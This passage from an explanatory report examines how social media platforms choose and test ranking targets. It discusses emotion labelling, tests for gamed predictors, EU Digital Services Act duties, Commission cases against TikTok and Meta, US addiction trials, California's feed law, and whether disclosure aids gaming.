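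The team can also repeat the judgements as it increases optimisation pressure, as OpenAI did with its gold reward model. In a feed, it might give comments a weight of 1, 2 or 5 in three random groups of users. If comments keep rising with the weight but the share of users who call their time well spent rises from 60 to 63 per cent and then falls to 58, the best of the three weights is 2. This is hard to do for many weights because each requires a large, long-running test. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms can explore only a small subset of the possible combinations in practice. Like the field experiments, the comparison does not measure how creators respond.

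### New annotators for emotion labels

Emotion labels need an additional check because they come from a panel that may not resemble the users. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) analysed four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. The labels describe the emotion a face expresses, not what the viewer feels. Separate groups of annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos with the same instructions. The table gives agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.

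| Expression | Within Mexico City | Within the other city | Between the two cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 (Budapest) | 0.47 |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 (Kuala Lumpur) | −0.03 |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 (Budapest) | 0.08 |

Within Mexico City, contentment labels are about as consistent as sadness labels, but they do not predict the contentment labels from Kuala Lumpur. A company that checked agreement only within Mexico City would miss this. For awe, annotators hardly agree even with others in their own city. To separate disagreement between cities from noise within them, Wong and colleagues divide the agreement between cities by the geometric mean of the agreement within them. The result is 0.69 for awe and −0.06 for contentment, so the cities see awe in fairly similar videos once the noise is taken into account.

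A more varied panel will probably agree less. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) analyses another round of the same task, in which international annotators agreed least of the four groups. Feelings evoked in viewers presumably vary at least as much as judgements of other people's faces. A team that discards videos with low agreement, as the V2V researchers did, would throw away much of the evidence that audiences differ. It would learn more by comparing agreement within and between groups, and could then predict some emotions separately for each audience.

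New annotators can also reveal gaming by labeling the clips that the predictor ranks highest. At VCE's rate of about 30 cents per clip, a new panel could label the top 1,000 clips for around 300 dollars in wages. Their labels will normally fall somewhat short of the predictions, because top-ranked clips tend to be ones the predictor overrated. If the gap grows from month to month, creators may have learned what raises the predictor's scores. This test would not detect clips that evoke real joy but leave regular viewers worse off after a year.

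### Clips edited to fool the predictor

A team can test for weaknesses before creators find them. It could take 200 clips and make a copy of each with an edit that might raise predicted joy, such as brighter colours or a smiling face in one corner. One random group of viewers would watch the originals and another the copies, and both would report how they felt. If the edit raised predicted joy by 20 points and reported joy by 2, nine-tenths of the predicted gain would be false. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge dropped a nuance classifier because its scores mostly depended on comment length. A similar test, with comments padded with empty sentences, could have revealed that problem.

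The team needs the viewers' reports to tell a trick from an improvement, since an edit that makes a clip funnier should also raise its predicted amusement. The test is less useful for a click predictor. A misleading thumbnail raises both real and predicted clicks, so the predictor would pass.

The test covers only the edits the team thinks of. If engineers retrain the predictor until added smiles no longer change its output, added sunsets may still do so, and a perfect result on the original 200 clips would then be weak evidence that the predictor tracks its goal. The team would have to keep inventing new edits, preferably with people who did not help build the predictor.

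## Outside access to ranking systems and the law on it

Holdout groups and archives of past experiments belong to the platform. Outsiders can read X's published code or copy feeds with a browser extension, but neither method shows what a company measured before it chose its ranking target. Regulators and courts can demand the internal records. The European Union does this mainly through supervision, while the United States has mainly used lawsuits.

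### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets rules for online platforms, with extra duties for "very large" ones with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. All the duties below now apply.

| Article | What the platform must do | Who can learn about the target |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain its main ranking parameters in its terms and conditions | Everyone |
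| 34, 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | Regulators, and the public through an edited report |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | The auditor, and the public through an edited report |
| 38 | Offer a feed that doesn't use profiling | Nobody directly |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and vetted researchers | Regulators and those researchers |

Article 27 covers more than the very large platforms, though the DSA generally exempts micro and small enterprises from it. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to name the criteria that are "most significant" in deciding what users see and to give reasons for their relative importance. Platforms don't have to publish any numbers. In the earlier example, the order of the walk photos and the bus lane post depends on whether a comment counts as much as two likes or five, but in either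 case a platform could truthfully write that comments count for more than likes. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, called the article "some progress" at a time when details of how recommendations work were scarce.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act come closer to requiring a check on whether a ranking target serves users. A very large platform must assess risks that include serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing, and the assessment must consider the design of its recommender. But the company writes the assessment and chooses most of the metrics in it, so it could report rising satisfaction on the same survey question whose answers its ranker was trained to predict.

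An auditor under Article 37 checks whether the company has met its duties, but doesn't have to find out whether users would be better off with another target. The company may remove confidential information from the report before publishing it, so the published version can be entirely favourable without revealing any weights or experiment results.

Article 38 lets users opt out of personalised ranking, but the alternative can still rank by engagement. For example, a list of the most-watched videos in the country ranks by engagement alone and uses no profile of the viewer.

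Article 40 is the most promising of these provisions for testing a target. Regulators can ask a company to explain how its recommender works and how it was tested. Since October 2025, vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU have also been able to apply for non-public data. The most useful data to request would be the results of a company's past A/B tests, covering both engagement and longer-term outcomes, because outsiders could then check whether changes that raised the proxy also advanced the goal. Verfassungsblog predicted that auditors would be able to use such research too.

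Before the DSA, platforms' terms of service hampered independent research, according to *Regulating high-reach AI*, a paper on the law's transparency rules. Access remains contested, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The law firm Freshfields expects data requests to create further difficulties for companies and authorities, and warns that technical documentation of a machine-learning system is often hard to understand on its own. A researcher who received only the ranking formula would have this problem, because the formula uses predicted probabilities from models that keep changing.

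### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission enforces these duties for the largest platforms. The table lists what the Commission had announced about TikTok and Meta by early November 2026, based on its press releases and a summary by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
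|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Transparency of advertising | Closed with binding commitments |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| 29 April 2026 | Meta | Age checks for children under 13 | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding |
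| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding resembles a charge. The company can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides, and none of the findings on recommenders has become a final decision. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that level of sales, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

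In February 2026, the European Commission objected that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use when it assessed its risks. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) mentions how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A platform already logs both, and a team with a growth target would normally welcome a rise in either. TikTok called the preliminary findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

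The July case against Meta has a similar basis. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) proposes changes that include a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. The announcement doesn't specify how much less, or what should replace engagement. It also doesn't estimate how much harm the present ranking does, although the Commission had seen Meta's internal data. The Commission may not need an estimate, because it alleges that Meta failed to assess and reduce a risk, which is easier to show than an effect on users' health.

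The November case deals most directly with ranking. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

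The "not interested" button can fail when the ranking system also counts viewing time. Suppose, for illustration, that watching a video to the end adds 1 point to its topic and pressing the button subtracts 5. If a teenager presses the button on one dieting video and then watches eight others to the end, the topic scores +3 and the feed keeps showing dieting videos. If the system ignored viewing time, the topic would score −5.

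Here a regulator is asking a platform to move from revealed towards stated preferences, which would probably help that teenager but would do less for someone who never presses anything. Without viewing time, the ranker has to rely on the remaining signals, most of which also measure engagement. Facebook's 2018 change also moved weight away from passive viewing, and publishers and political parties responded with posts that started arguments. A regulator would want experiments on what replaces viewing time before making its removal compulsory. Some of these could come from the regular algorithm testing that the Commission suggested to TikTok.

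Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises another objection, this one about procedure, and questions the legality and function of the findings against Meta. A preliminary finding gives a company reason to change its product before anyone has tested the reasoning behind the finding. Outsiders can do little to test it because they can read the press release but not the evidence in the case file.

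### What American trials brought out

In the United States, the internal evidence has mostly emerged through lawsuits over harm to children. In the first to reach a verdict in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had led to addiction and depression. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Both companies said they would appeal. The trial judge let the verdict stand in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

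Much of the questioning of Mark Zuckerberg was about one proxy, the time people spend on the app.

- In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg gave his goal for 2016 as a 12 per cent increase in time spent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). He replied that Meta no longer has such goals.
- A 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram in which average daily use grew from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that these amounted to an effort to maximise scrolling, the Daily Journal reports.
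- Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent, according to the television station KVIA.

Zuckerberg told the jury that time spent is a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a long session may only mean that the user can't stop. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes signs of this in Meta's internal studies, in which teenagers wished they could spend less time on Instagram but could not stop. The researchers called this "an addict's narrative".

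These documents contain more information about goals than about the ranking function. A team can have a target for minutes per day while the ranker predicts likes and shares, and dropping the team's target doesn't remove watch time from the ranker. The closest thing to testimony about the formula is an insider's remark, quoted in California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". This is one employee's opinion and doesn't include the formula's weights.

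The verdict is also narrower evidence than the headlines suggested. The jurors, who weren't unanimous, decided that negligent design had harmed one person. They did not compare engagement ranking with any alternative. That same week, a jury in a separate trial in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Lawyers in that trial had produced a company researcher's statement that Facebook's average net effect on wellbeing was "slightly negative". Zuckerberg answered that this was not the general consensus as he understood it, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. The researcher was describing outside studies of Facebook as a whole, so the statement, even if right, doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

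A third trial, in a case brought by a coalition of states in federal court in Oakland, ended in its second week. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, while denying the allegations. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the changes to Facebook and Instagram, including an option for a feed without personalisation and a two-hour daily limit for minors that only a parent can lift. Meta must also give an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources", and the auditor has the right to speak to the state attorneys general. The agreement still needed the judge's approval when the parties announced it.

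The auditor could affect ranking targets more than the optional feed does. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that, according to an internal document from the trial, only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which Mosseri had promoted in public. If the new feed were as unpopular, more than 98 per cent of teenagers would stay with the old ranking. Parents will be able to make the new feed the default, which may increase its use. Fortune (2026) describes a document shown to jurors about how Meta responds to regulators, which includes the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

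### State laws that regulate the data behind a feed

California's Assembly Bill 1709, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes further than the settlement. From 1 January 2027, it bars platforms from giving users under 16 an "addictive feed". According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, the law defines this as a feed that uses information associated with a user or device to recommend, select or prioritise users' posts.

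The definition concerns the data used to produce a ranking and does not specify the ranking's target. It gives some odd results when applied to the targets compared so far.

| Feed for a 15-year-old | Uses information about the user? | Restricted on that definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Videos this user will probably watch longest | Yes | Yes |
| Videos this user would probably call worth the time | Yes | Yes |
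| Most-watched videos in the state | No | No |
| Videos a paid panel found most pleasant | No | No |

The second feed is meant to serve the user's considered wishes, and the third is plain engagement ranking. A legislator might still defend the line, because a feed with no data about a teenager can't detect that dieting videos keep her awake. The line is also much easier to enforce than a rule about targets, since an inspector can more easily check whether a system uses personal data than whether it serves anyone's wellbeing.

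Google, Meta and TikTok each sued on 4 November to block the law, and no court had ruled by 6 November. They argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In its complaint, quoted in *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026), Meta describes its ranking of posts as "editorial judgments". The companies also rely on Section 230, the federal statute that broadly shields platforms from liability for what users post. Google adds that personalised recommendations help young people find videos suited to their age. If the courts accept the speech argument, a law that ordered platforms to rank by survey answers would presumably face the same objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that runs no feed, called the law "a massive privacy and free speech nightmare". Platforms would have to verify users' ages to comply.

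### Emotion labels and the EU's AI Act

A platform that ranked by emotion would also have to consider the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

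An app that watched its viewers through the phone's camera and inferred amusement from their smiles would fall under this definition. An app that read their brain signals, as EEG-SVRec did, very probably would too. A model trained on VCE seems to fall outside it, because the model predicts from a video how people in general will feel, without measuring anyone who is watching. A model that predicted sadness from a user's viewing history would use personal data, but a list of watched videos isn't ordinarily biometric.

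The law may cover labels for *expressed* emotion even where it does not cover labels for evoked emotion. Software that detects anger in the faces of people in an uploaded video is inferring emotions from biometric data, even if it does not analyze the viewer. Detecting anger in the text of a post, as Jigsaw's classifiers do with moral outrage, does not involve inferring emotions from biometric data.

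A system that meets the definition faces different rules in different settings. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't cover an ordinary feed at home. Since August 2026 anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it. The heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes emotion recognition, don't apply yet.

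The definition depends on a system's input data, so it is a poor guide to how a ranking can affect people. A platform could predict which videos will make lonely users sadder, and show them more of those videos because they keep watching, without processing a face. The DSA's duty to assess risks to wellbeing would still cover that feed if the platform were large enough.

### Whether disclosure helps people game the target

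Companies object that publishing details of a ranking helps people exploit it, and the DSA has exceptions that partly address this concern. A platform can omit information from its public reports if publishing it would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service, and it can ask for changes to a researcher's data request on similar grounds.

The usual reply is that secrecy has not prevented gaming. While Facebook's weights were secret, users pushed posts up the feed with single-character comments, and political parties in several countries learned that attacks on opponents did well. They did not need the formula because they could see which posts succeeded. In the CHASE simulation, too, the rewriting model had only information about which documents had ranked highly and which features they shared.

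Secrecy is not enough to prevent gaming, but it may still reduce it. Nobody has compared a secret ranking with an otherwise identical public one. The risk also depends on what is disclosed. Creators learn little from the names of signals, because they have already guessed most of them. If they know the weights, they can work out what to ask of their audience, and may switch from asking for likes to asking people to copy the link. Releasing a trained model is riskier, because creators can then practise on it in private.

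Suppose a model predicts how much joy a video will evoke, and small edits to the thumbnail change its prediction at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points, without changing how much joy viewers feel. A creator who must post each version to test it might try 10, and the best would raise the predicted score by about 8 points on average. With a copy of the model, the creator could try 1,000 versions overnight and raise the score by about 16. The creator would also see exact scores instead of guessing them from a noisy audience count.

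The case for secrecy is stronger for emotion predictors than for most engagement signals. A creator who knows exactly how much a comment counts in the ranking still has to get people to comment, but one who has the emotion model only has to fool the model. Surveys fall in between. Every respondent sees the question, so hiding its wording achieves little, but a platform can keep secret which viewers it will ask and when.

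Secrecy also hides mistakes. Facebook users who tapped "angry" as a complaint could not have known that it promoted the post. Disclosing the weight would have taught propagandists little, since they could already see that anger spread, and it would have given everyone else a reason to stop pressing the button. For a trained model, Article 40 offers a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. A vetted researcher can test the predictor on edited clips inside the company's systems and publish the error rates, without creators getting a copy to practise on.
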